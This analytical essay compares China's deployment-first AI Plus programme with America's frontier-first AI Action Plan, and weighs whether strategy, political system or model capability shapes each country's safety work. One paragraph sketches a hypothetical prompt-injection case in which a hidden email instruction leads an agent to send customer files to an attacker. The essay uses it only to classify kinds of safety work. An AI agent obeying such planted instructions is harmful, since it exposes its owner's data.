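# Deployment-First and Frontier-First National AI Strategies and the Safety Work Each Produces

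## Two national strategies and three kinds of safety work

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what it wants from artificial intelligence and how it intends to get it. China and the United States, which have the two largest AI industries, have published plans with different priorities. China has a deployment-first strategy, whose main targets concern how widely the economy and public services use AI. The United States has a frontier-first strategy, whose main aim is to lead in building the most capable models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached.

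The choice might shape what a country means by AI safety. A government that wants AI in every factory and clinic has an obvious reason to care whether it works there, while one that wants the world's most powerful model has an obvious reason to ask how that model could be misused. We need evidence to tell whether governments act on these reasons. Their strategies alone can't show this, because China and the United States differ in so many other ways.

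An outsider can tell the strategies apart by the targets a government sets, what its officials count as success, and where the money goes. Targets are the best evidence, because lower officials have to meet them. Officials' boasts are nearly as good, since a planner who announces an adoption rate defines success differently from a president who announces a lead over a rival. Spending is harder to interpret. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, but this is corporate rather than federal money. The Chinese state is more directly involved. In February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, who chairs the commission that supervises state-owned companies, told the largest of them to provide computing infrastructure and spread AI across sectors, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better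 serve overall development* (2026). Even there, the amount spent on computing does not settle which strategy a country follows, because the same data centre can be used to train a frontier model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

### China's AI Plus programme

The main deployment document is *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, usually known as the AI Plus Opinions. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued it to every province and ministry in August 2025. Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The goal for 2035 is only general, a fully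 "intelligent" economy and society.

These are targets for how widely AI is used, but the State Council did not specify whether the 70% refers to people, households, firms or devices sold. Local governments have adopted the measure anyway and set higher targets. Chongqing, a municipality in the southwest, aims for more than 70% by 2026 and more than 80% by 2027 in its own AI Plus plan, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025).

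The programme has six fields of action. In science and technology, the State Council wants AI to speed up discovery and the move from laboratory to product. The industry field covers factories, farms and services, and the consumption field covers assistants, AI companions and smart devices. The field of people's livelihoods covers work, schooling, health and elder care. Governance covers areas from city administration to disaster warning and public security. Global cooperation covers open-source models, help for poorer countries and a leading role for the United Nations. Ministries have since added plans for individual sectors, such as MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

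The last of the fourteen numbered headings is devoted to safety. Under it, the State Council asks for protection of algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications, and for prevention of risks from black-box models (whose workings people cannot inspect), hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It also asks for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Under the previous heading, it calls for better security assessment and registration of AI systems. Most of this concerns systems already in use. The document does not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control, although in a passage on global governance the State Council asks that AI development be "safe, reliable, and controllable", which is broad enough to cover both.

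AI Plus remains current policy. In late 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council again stressed its full implementation, in a wider document on industrial policy. Officials report progress using the same measure as the targets. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that coordinates the programme, says the overall penetration rate of AI in China's key industries has passed 80%, according to *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua.

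That number is hard to use because Xinhua did not list the key industries or explain what the percentage is based on. It could mean that over 80% of the firms in those industries use some AI, or that at least some firms do in over 80% of the industries, which is a far weaker claim. It is also unclear how much AI a firm must use to be counted. The figure concerns industries, whereas the AI Plus target concerns devices and agents, so it cannot show that China has met the 70% goal early.

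Two days after Xinhua's report, 经济日报's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Economic Daily, gave lower figures for manufacturers above the official size threshold. In the first half of 2026, these manufacturers had adopted AI in 34.2% of the "key scenarios" for its use. By the end of September, just over 30% of them used AI, and 10.6% of them had used large models to change how they do business. Both sets of numbers can be true only if manufacturing lags behind other key industries or the 80% figure uses a loose definition.

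Counts of individual users vary as much. The official internet information centre put generative AI users at over 700 million in June 2026, up by 98 million since December, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). That implies about 600 million at the end of 2025. Microsoft's estimate from November 2025, which covered only people of working age, comes to about 150 million. The difference in age groups cannot explain a fourfold gap, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of use.

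### Artificial general intelligence as a Chinese goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Several American companies have declared it their goal, and many in Washington assume that Beijing wants it too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke disputed that assumption in The Wire China in 2025. They argued that China's top leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target, and that it was unclear whether those leaders even thought it desirable. Most influential policy advisers regarded current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a state crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The leadership wanted AI to bring growth that no longer depended on cheap exports.

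The AI Plus Opinions fit this reading, since they do not mention AGI. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions among Chinese executives who do talk about it. The advisers' doubts are the part of the argument most likely to be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since 2025. Beijing could also be pursuing AGI without announcing it. The public record supports only the claim that AGI is not among the goals for which Beijing holds its officials accountable.

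### America's AI Action Plan and what followed

The main frontier-first document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race". In the foreword, President Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Presidential advisers Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who signed the introduction, describe the plan as a "roadmap to victory". Its three pillars are faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It includes recommendations on testing models and on ideological bias, but no national adoption percentage like China's 70%.

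"Dominance" is a vaguer goal than a lead in model capability. The government's own summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the benefits, which is closer to market share than to having the best model. The frontier aim is more explicit in *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), a White House order that Trump signed on the day the plan appeared. It says the United States must lead in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and also get the rest of the world to adopt American AI.

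Several federal policies have since built on the plan. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state laws that he saw as obstructing a national AI policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions two steps taken in 2026. In March Trump proposed a legislative framework covering subjects that include children, creators, free speech and the workforce. In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

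The biggest addition is the White House's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or clearance.

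Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a sharp turn from the earlier hands-off approach. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described a narrowed order that does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. Axios is right about the order's legal force, because the text leaves every developer free to decline, but Cameron is right that the government had a new interest in seeing the strongest models early. The aim of the Action Plan did not change. The order refers to "our global AI dominance", and when Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May, he said that the United States was leading China and everybody else and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

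Later events that year were consistent with this approach. An official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On September 29 the White House presented an accord with the industry, and the vice president expressed a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order changed only the name and left the legal definition as it was, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so it was not in itself a commitment to build superintelligent machines.

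### Where the labels strain

Neither government would accept that it had chosen between adoption and capability. American policy promotes both. The export order is about adoption abroad, the agreements on classified networks are plainly deployment, and in the June order the government takes credit for speeding up "responsible AI adoption across government and industry".

China also backs model development. The State Council's AI Plus Opinions call for basic research in AI theory, new model architectures, breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, supported by more state funding and patient capital. In China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025), Sun Xin, an engineer at the state research institute CAICT, described official policy as giving "equal emphasis" to technological innovation and application. Chinese companies are racing to build world-class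 models too.

So the labels describe emphasis, which is easiest to see when the aims conflict. Trump held back a security measure because it might slow the leaders down. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* sets out a theory of value under which AI that Chinese firms build into leading industries could be valuable even if the country's best models and chips lag behind. A government that believes this can accept second place at the frontier. No American official has said anything comparable about second place. Chinese analysts draw the same contrast. Li Shupin, of a state institute for the electronics industry, told 经济日报 that the United States starts from fundamental breakthroughs and works outwards, while China starts from industrial demand. He put the European Union in a separate category, as a power that leads with rules. The EU is one of several mixed cases, including Britain.

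The deployment-first label fits China better than the frontier-first label fits the United States. China has published a numerical target that its officials are supposed to meet, whereas the American label is based on statements about leadership and the conduct of private companies. The US administration has also seemed more sceptical of AGI than those companies are, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted in The Wire China.

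A deployment-first strategy also does not guarantee more deployment. The surveys CSIS collected contradict each other. In July 2024 a survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found 83% of Chinese organisations using generative AI against 65% of American ones, though slightly more of the Americans had fully implemented it. McKinsey's figures from March 2025 were nearly level, at 56% for Greater China and 57% for North America. In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% in China. China does have a clear lead in factory robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024 against 394,000 in America. If safety work follows the AI people use rather than the strategy their government announces, the United States has about as much reason as China to worry about systems that fail in daily use.

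### Three kinds of safety work

Content control is safety work that governs what an AI system may say or show, including political limits, labels on AI-made material and the protection of minors. For example, it leads Chinese chatbots to decline to discuss sensitive political topics. Political limits on output also exist outside China. In July 2025 Trump barred the federal government from using models with what the White House called "ideological biases or social agendas".

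Reliability work makes deployed systems do their task correctly, resist attack and fail without serious harm. For example, an engineer might test whether an inspection camera still catches cracked parts after the lighting on the production line changes. China has more than 10,000 advanced smart factories that use AI for quality inspection and fault diagnosis, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Manufacturers have their own reasons to pay for reliability work. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's development research centre, told the newspaper that the main obstacles to large-scale adoption in manufacturing are strict data and reliability requirements, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the limits of large models.

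Catastrophic-risk work is research, testing and rules aimed at rare harms on a very large scale, such as an AI-aided biological attack or loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A laboratory does this work when it checks, before releasing a model, whether the model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The classified cyber tests in the June 2026 order also count to the extent that officials fear attacks that could bring down critical infrastructure. The same order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws, which is closer to reliability work.

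Some cases could fall under more than one kind of safety work. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and customer files. An attacker sends a message that contains a hidden instruction, and the agent treats it as a command from its owner and mails the files to the attacker. The agent has failed at its job and failed to resist an attack, so a defence against this trick looks like reliability work. A data regulator might instead see a system that disclosed information it must not disclose, and respond with rules on output that resemble content control. If the agent also had the passwords to a regional power grid, the weakness would be technically the same, but the possible harm would be much greater, and a test for it would start to look like catastrophic-risk work.

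It makes sense to sort such cases by the harm the work is meant to prevent. Protecting customer files from a deceived agent is then reliability work, while protecting the grid from an agent deceived in the same way is catastrophic-risk work if the aim is to prevent a mass blackout. The categories still overlap somewhat, because one technical fix can serve both purposes. Counts of safety papers or standards will also depend on what the person counting thinks each one was meant to prevent.

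### The word anquan

Chinese sources are hard to translate precisely because the word anquan (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the AI Plus Opinions, warns in a note that the translator used discretion in choosing between "safety", "security" and "safety and security". The English wording can mislead. For example, the heading over the State Council's main safety passage reads "Boost security capability levels", but the risks listed under it include hallucinations and bias, which few English speakers would call security problems. Elsewhere in the document, "safety and security governance" refers largely to using AI for public safety, in policing, workplace inspection and disaster response, and has little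 to do with whether the AI itself is safe.

In Chinese, too, the word covers concerns as different as cyberattack, human control of AI and faulty output. All three appear within two paragraphs of the 经济日报 article's section on keeping AI anquan and controllable. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, warns that agents can now find software flaws cheaply and in bulk, and insists that humans keep the final power to judge, supervise and intervene. The economist Zhu Keli then lists hallucination, bias and data leaks.

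English has this problem too. The June 2026 American order has "security" in its title and covers both patching rural hospitals' computers and giving the government early access to frontier models. But readers of English can usually tell from the noun whether a text means accidents or attacks, while readers of Chinese policy have to infer it from the risks the text goes on to name. For the same reason, counting how often "safety" appears in translated Chinese documents mostly measures translators' word choices.

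## The case that strategy sets safety priorities

One explanation for the difference in safety work is that people guard against the harms they can see, and a national strategy largely determines which harms those are. Mass deployment lets ordinary users see everyday failures, while the companies that train the most capable models are the first to learn how those models could be misused. If each country responds to the harms it sees, China would put most of its effort into reliability, plus whatever content control its users' complaints call for, and the United States would put most of its effort into catastrophic risk.

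Several analysts hold parts of this view, and AEI's *China's AI Strategy* presents nearly all of it. It says American officials and researchers "obsess over safety, alignment" and AGI, while Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term adoption. That description fits American researchers better than American officials, whose documents are mostly about dominance. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, uses the stag hunt from game theory, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch hares alone. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares, which are everyday uses in factories, hospitals and schools. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China appears to be running a different AI race, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes two "different theories of how AI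 competition is won".

These claims are mostly about strategy, and connecting them to safety takes a further step. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, suggests that step when he calls China a live experiment in "policies that drive, and in turn respond to, rapid nationwide AI diffusion". Diffusion could prompt a policy response in at least four ways: through complaints, the need for public trust, the powers regulators happen to have, and tests.

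### Complaints from mass use

A system with many users makes many small mistakes. Some of the people affected complain to the company, to a local office or online. The complaints reach officials responsible for public order or a particular industry, who cannot ignore them for long. The officials write a rule or put pressure on the company, and the company assigns engineers to stop that complaint from coming back, even if no one involved has a theory of AI risk.

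Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes Baidu's rollout of driverless taxis across Wuhan in AI Proem's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*. During the rollout, a local taxi company published an open letter accusing ride-hailing platforms and autonomous vehicles of destroying drivers' livelihoods. A couple of days later a Baidu taxi hit a pedestrian, apparently without serious injury, and a large online argument about AI and jobs followed. Two Chinese policy specialists separately told Sheehan that this small incident had changed the government's thinking. When he asked a group of Chinese policy specialists to rank seven AI risks in early 2024, they put the effect on jobs sixth, but by early 2025 some of them had changed their minds. Chinese labour mediation bodies have since declared that an employer may not dismiss someone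 because AI can now do the job.

This is good evidence that a local grievance can quickly reach top officials, but weaker evidence about safety work. The collision was a reliability problem, but officials responded mainly to the loudest complaint, which was about employment. None of the three kinds of safety work covers employment. Some of the response was not about the technology at all, which suggests that complaints can lead to content control as easily as to better engineering. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the Communist Party now also worries about public anxiety itself. The government has told online platforms to tone down videos warning that anyone who fails to adopt OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, will be left behind.

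Widespread use can also prompt safety rules in a frontier-first country. Many American states now regulate chatbots to protect minors or people with mental health problems, according to Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026). This required many users but no deployment target. Strategy matters here to the extent that it increases use, and it is unclear how much China's has done so because adoption surveys conflict.

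### Why frequent harms get the attention

Everyday faults could draw a lot of safety work toward them when AI is widely used. Suppose people in one country give AI systems a billion tasks a day, and a particular fault affects 1 task in 10,000. The fault then occurs 100,000 times a day. If users complain about 1 in 100 of those cases, that one fault leads to 1,000 complaints a day.

Engineers can also measure such a fault precisely. If the errors are independent, chance alone will rarely move the daily count by more than about 600. An engineer who reduces the fault by a tenth will see the count fall from about 100,000 to about 90,000 the next day, and can be confident that the repair worked.

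Suppose the same country has gone a year without an AI catastrophe. If catastrophes occur independently, at a constant average rate of r a year, the probability of a year with none is e⁻ʳ. This is about 0.05 for r = 3, so one year without a catastrophe lets us rule out rates above three a year at 95% confidence. We cannot rule out lower rates at that confidence. With an average of one catastrophe a year, for example, 37% of years would have none.

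Three catastrophes a year would be intolerable, even though three in 365 billion tasks is only about one in every 120 billion. To rule out a rate above one per century with the same confidence, the country would need 300 years without a catastrophe, and even that assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Developers replace their models often and users keep finding new uses for them, so much of the old record stops applying. The assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker searches for the one request that works.

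An official who reduces a common fault can show the result to a superior within days, but one who cuts the frequency of a catastrophe from once in ten years to once in a hundred will probably have nothing to show. The chance of a year without a catastrophe rises from 90% to 99%, and such a year looks the same either way. Where budgets depend on visible results, money will gradually shift to reducing common faults, even if the catastrophe would do more damage than all of them together.

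Since everyday use reveals so little about rare harms, finding them requires testing what a model could do before someone does it. The companies with the most capable models are in the best position to do this testing. Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that, according to JPMorganChase, had escaped the most advanced human experts. Lohn testified in April 2026 that the companies working with such models had a backlog of thousands of new vulnerabilities. American officials could therefore learn of a danger from what the model could do, without waiting for an attack, and the White House ordered its classified cyber tests that June. We would expect this sequence if strategy sets safety priorities, though it doesn't prove that the findings led to the order.

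### Adoption and public trust

A government with an adoption target needs people to be willing to use AI. A widely reported failure makes some of them less willing and puts the target at risk, so the officials responsible for meeting the target have a reason to prevent failures even if they care little about safety for its own sake. A government that measures success by the strength of its best model has less reason to worry about such failures, because a model can top the rankings while much of the public distrusts it.

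Graylin makes a version of this argument to Americans. He thinks that reasonable safety rules for US laboratories would calm a growing public fear of AI, which he calls "certain to hinder" the country's ability to use the technology. "Certain" is too strong, because all three adoption surveys that CSIS compared found use rising fast. Fear and use can evidently grow together, at least for a while. People may distrust AI in general and still find a chatbot useful, or have to use AI at work.

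The argument is more convincing for business customers than for the general public. A factory owner can measure how many cracked parts an inspection camera misses, and will not buy one that misses too many, however reassuring the publicity. With the general public, a government can manage the news, which is easier than fixing the product. Sheehan told AI Proem about a Chinese state media article arguing that AI must be controllable, but that people's anxiety about AI must be controlled too. Officials who need public trust can therefore pursue it through reliability work or content control, and content control is unusually easy for a country that already has a tight grip on its media.

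### Where regulators have leverage

Officials can only regulate a company at points where they have leverage over it. Rules, staff and expertise build up around those points, and over time officials come to treat "safety" as whatever an inspector can check there. The natural point for a deployment-first government is the launch of a product, while a frontier-first government would focus on the training of a model, because few companies have the chips to train the largest models and a government can find all of them.

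China's rules fit this description well. *Nathan Goes to China*, a summer 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, explains that they apply to the service a company offers to the public rather than to the underlying model. Services go through a provincial review and then a national one, and the CAC, China's internet regulator, keeps a registry of those it approves. In 2023, the CAC stopped companies from launching ChatGPT competitors for roughly six months while officials wrote the standards. The reasoning behind the approach is partly practical. Hardly anyone in a mental health crisis will run a trillion-parameter model at home, so the rules focus on the business that offers the model to them.

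A reviewer at this point sees little beyond what the service does to users in China. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a 2026 paper on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify), notes that the Chinese service rules give no power to recall copies held abroad. The paper also finds that China and the United States intervene at different stages. American policy restricts the supply of chips and chip-making equipment to strategic competitors, long before any product is released.

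But the American half of the argument is shaky. Chip controls are the federal government's strongest means of controlling training, but they restrict foreign rivals rather than the American companies that train the strongest models. The voluntary early access under the June 2026 order comes after a model is finished, so it is closer to a launch review than to supervision of training. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. Caixin Global reports that California and New York require developers of frontier models to have safety frameworks. Apart from those state requirements, developers have the most power over American training runs.

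Strategy also does not explain where China's leverage came from. The government created the CAC in 2014, largely to bring the internet under political control, and the agency held its powers over online services long before AI Plus.

### What gets tested

Tests influence where a company directs its effort. Once a launch or a reputation depends on a test, managers assign staff and computing power to passing it. Those staff become experts in the harm it measures and help design the next version. If a harm has no test, there is no score to improve, so a manager who assigns engineers to it cannot easily defend the decision. Chinese companies may feel this pressure more sharply because they have fewer advanced chips, and running elaborate tests for dangerous abilities takes chips away from serving customers.

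The tests do differ between the two countries. Western laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Sheehan told AI Proem he was fairly confident that no Chinese company tests for such risks with nearly the intensity of OpenAI or Anthropic. CAICT, the state research institute, has invited Chinese companies to register for a different set of tests, its first safety and security assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

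However, tests are unlikely to be the original cause of safety priorities. Somebody has to care about a harm before they will pay to measure it, so tests are better at maintaining priorities than creating them. A Chinese laboratory can also copy a foreign test without its government changing strategy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of frontier risks, for example, use some of the same methods as American and British ones.

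### Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case that adoption matters more than invention. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every part of an economy can use. He argues that a country gains lasting power from such a technology much more by spreading it widely than by inventing it first, because widespread use raises productivity and so sustains the economic growth that later pays for military and political influence.

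The evidence is historical. Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) gives Ding's example of a British process for making cheap wrought iron in the late 1700s. Its main effect on growth did not come until about 1815, when iron machinery had begun to spread through other industries. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were all more scientifically advanced than the United States, but it still overtook them. In Ding's account, it did so because its new technical colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who had close ties to industry and spread the use of machine tools from one trade to the next.

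Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, applied the theory to China and found the country weak at spreading new technology, which it now emphasises. He split the indicators in a 2020 global innovation ranking into measures of invention and measures of spread. China's average rank was 13.8 for invention, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for spread, against America's 26.9. He called this a "diffusion deficit". The figures are old, but they suggest that AI Plus could also be read as an attempt to fix a weakness.

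If Ding is right, safety rules for leading laboratories set a country back less than their opponents say. When the gains from a technology take decades to arrive, a few months' delay for testing hardly affects them. Ding told the Senate that claims of American regulation letting China race ahead "do not hold water". At the time, he could also point to a large American lead, since he and two co-authors had estimated that Chinese language models were years behind. Graylin now puts the gap at two to three months, so the argument depends mostly on the slow pace of diffusion.

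The theory also implies that reliability affects national power, because a fault that keeps small firms from using AI holds back the whole economy. To speed adoption, Ding recommends training many more AI engineers and sending advisers to small businesses. These people would also be the ones to notice and fix faults. He is wary of governments imposing standards early, since officials who don't yet understand a technology may lock in an outdated version of it. This concern applies to China's approach, even though the theory supports its aims.

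Ding's theory cannot show that catastrophic risks are small. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy*, he compares AI to electricity rather than to a bomb and doubts that any country will gain a sudden, decisive advantage. But he also says there that he may be wrong and that governments should prepare for the worst cases. He told the Senate that his theory concerns economic competition and applies less to the other ways AI affects national security. Mythos therefore falls outside the theory. A model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws can do damage in its first week, without first spreading through the economy.

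### What would count against the view

If strategy sets safety priorities, the priorities should change after the strategy does. China's record fits this poorly because many of its content rules came years before AI Plus. Ding said in 2022 that both governments were too preoccupied with breakthroughs, which weakens the possible reply that China has always favoured application.

Another piece of evidence against the view would be a deployment-first country doing serious work on catastrophic risks while keeping its strategy. China shows some signs of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found China talking more concretely about catastrophic risks even as it invested heavily in deployment, and in February 2025 China launched an association as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes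 the major powers as starting to agree on this one subject, and visitors to the 2026 Shanghai AI conference reported a growing research field. Sheehan, more cautiously, sees a large increase in talk and official documents but no concrete, binding safeguards. For now, a defender of the view can say that China's spending and rules still follow its strategy, but that defence would fail if Beijing made tests for loss of control compulsory and kept its adoption targets unchanged.

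A third possibility is that strategy and safety priorities have a common cause and neither produces the other. Singer and Sheehan (2025) found in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy swings between control and growth as the country's view of its own technology and economy changes. A government that thinks it is behind might choose deployment because it can't win at the frontier, and neglect frontier risks because it expects others to face them first. Sheehan's remark to AI Proem that "when you're behind the frontier, you're not as worried about frontier risks" links lower concern to being behind, without mentioning strategy.

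Evidence from most countries can't show whether strategy or capability sets safety priorities. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined African national AI strategies and found that all of them stress development, while their attention to safety is uneven and mostly concerns near-term risks. Strategy could explain this pattern, but so could the lack of frontier models to worry about. A more informative case would be a Chinese company clearly taking the lead in capability while AI Plus stayed in force. Chinese safety work should then stay much the same if strategy matters more, whereas tests for dangerous abilities should become routine in China within a few model generations if capability does.

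## The rival explanations: political system and model capability

China's deployment strategy poorly explains its political rules on AI, because most of those rules came before AI Plus. Safety priorities may instead depend on the political system, in which case a government that already controls speech will also control what AI says, whatever else it wants from the technology. Or they may depend on model capability, with developers taking up catastrophic risks once their own models come close to being dangerous.

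### Control of speech before AI

China's State Council issued the *Internet Information Service Management Measures* in September 2000 (English version from DigiChina). The rules banned nine kinds of content on websites, including material that subverted state authority, harmed national honour or spread rumours that disturbed social order. Commercial sites needed a licence, and other sites had to register. A company that found banned content on its site had to remove it, keep a record and report it to the authorities.

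*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that the censors cared most about preventing collective action. The researchers collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the government could delete them, then compared the posts that disappeared with those that survived. Posts that might spur people to act together were at high risk of deletion, but even vitriolic criticism of the state did not make deletion more likely. Regulators later applied a similar test to AI. A company must register an algorithm with the government if the algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise society.

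The first detailed AI rules grew out of a dispute over news in China. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) follows them back to Toutiao, a ByteDance app whose algorithm picked stories to suit each reader. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that he did not want to teach users values and that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party's main newspaper soon replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised. Sheehan explains that the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for promoting a story, but Toutiao had given that decision to an algorithm.

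China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on synthetic media in January 2023, and those on generative AI that summer. All three came before AI Plus, the first by more than three years. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) calls information control "a central goal" of all three, although it discusses a draft of the generative AI rules.

China's choice of which AI technology to regulate first also supports the political explanation. It began with recommendation algorithms, which get little attention in international debates about AI governance because most people there consider them fairly harmless. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that China classifies AI risks mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, while the European Union looks at potential harm to individual rights.

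Politics can influence AI output in a democracy too. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that private developers can push their own ideology with the methods that make models safer. The political explanation therefore works best for compulsory limits that cover every public service, a kind of limit American developers do not face.

### AI promotion before AI Plus

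Defenders of the strategy explanation can reply that China's push to deploy AI began before AI Plus. In July 2017 the State Council published a national AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). Its goals for 2025 included wide use of AI in manufacturing, medicine, cities, farming and defence, and a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. A plan from May 2016, translated in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, had already called for "large-scale application of AI". Counting from that plan, China promoted AI for more than five years before its first binding AI rules took effect.

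Public complaints also shaped those rules. In September 2020 a Chinese magazine reported that delivery apps set deadlines so short that riders ran red lights to meet them. The article spread widely and caused an outcry. Less than a year later, the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included protection for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason. Similarly, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release in August 2019, and rules on labelling fake video followed that November.

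This reply only partly succeeds. The 2017 plan was not clearly deployment-first, since it also aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Toutiao dates from 2012, so neither plan caused its early growth. The content bans date from 2000, before Toutiao and both plans. Mass use explains well when China regulated a technology and why it added some of the extra clauses, but the political system better explains why the rules centred on control of information each time.

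The two causes also worked together in the delivery case. According to Sheehan, the CAC is sensitive to public anger because its job is to monitor and censor online discussion. While regulators were responding to the riders' grievance, police were detaining strike leaders. This fits King and colleagues' finding that the government tolerates complaints but fears collective action.

### Why capability might come first

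According to the capability explanation, testing safeguards becomes more useful as models become more capable. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its safeguards stop a model from helping someone make a dangerous virus. If the model knows too little biology to help, the test will have the same result with or without safeguards, and the developer learns almost nothing about them. Once the model can do some of the work, the test can show whether the safeguards are effective. The developer also has a stronger reason to pay for the test, because the danger is no longer hypothetical.

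Models passed through this range quickly. UK AISI, the British government institute that tests frontier models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models went from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to tasks for experts with ten years' experience in 2025. Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Meanwhile, more developers adopted frontier safety frameworks, published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year.

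METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares companies' safety frameworks, notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophic ones. Neither company is known for building the most capable models, so this fits the capability explanation, but both sell to businesses and may be responding to their customers instead.

Chinese research has changed in roughly the order that this explanation predicts. The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI found in its first survey of the field that Chinese safety evaluations did not focus on dangerous capabilities, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. Its later survey found more attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse. One Chinese state-affiliated think tank has nearly stated this reasoning outright. It accepted that people could lose control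 of AGI but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

### Catastrophic-risk work without leading laboratories

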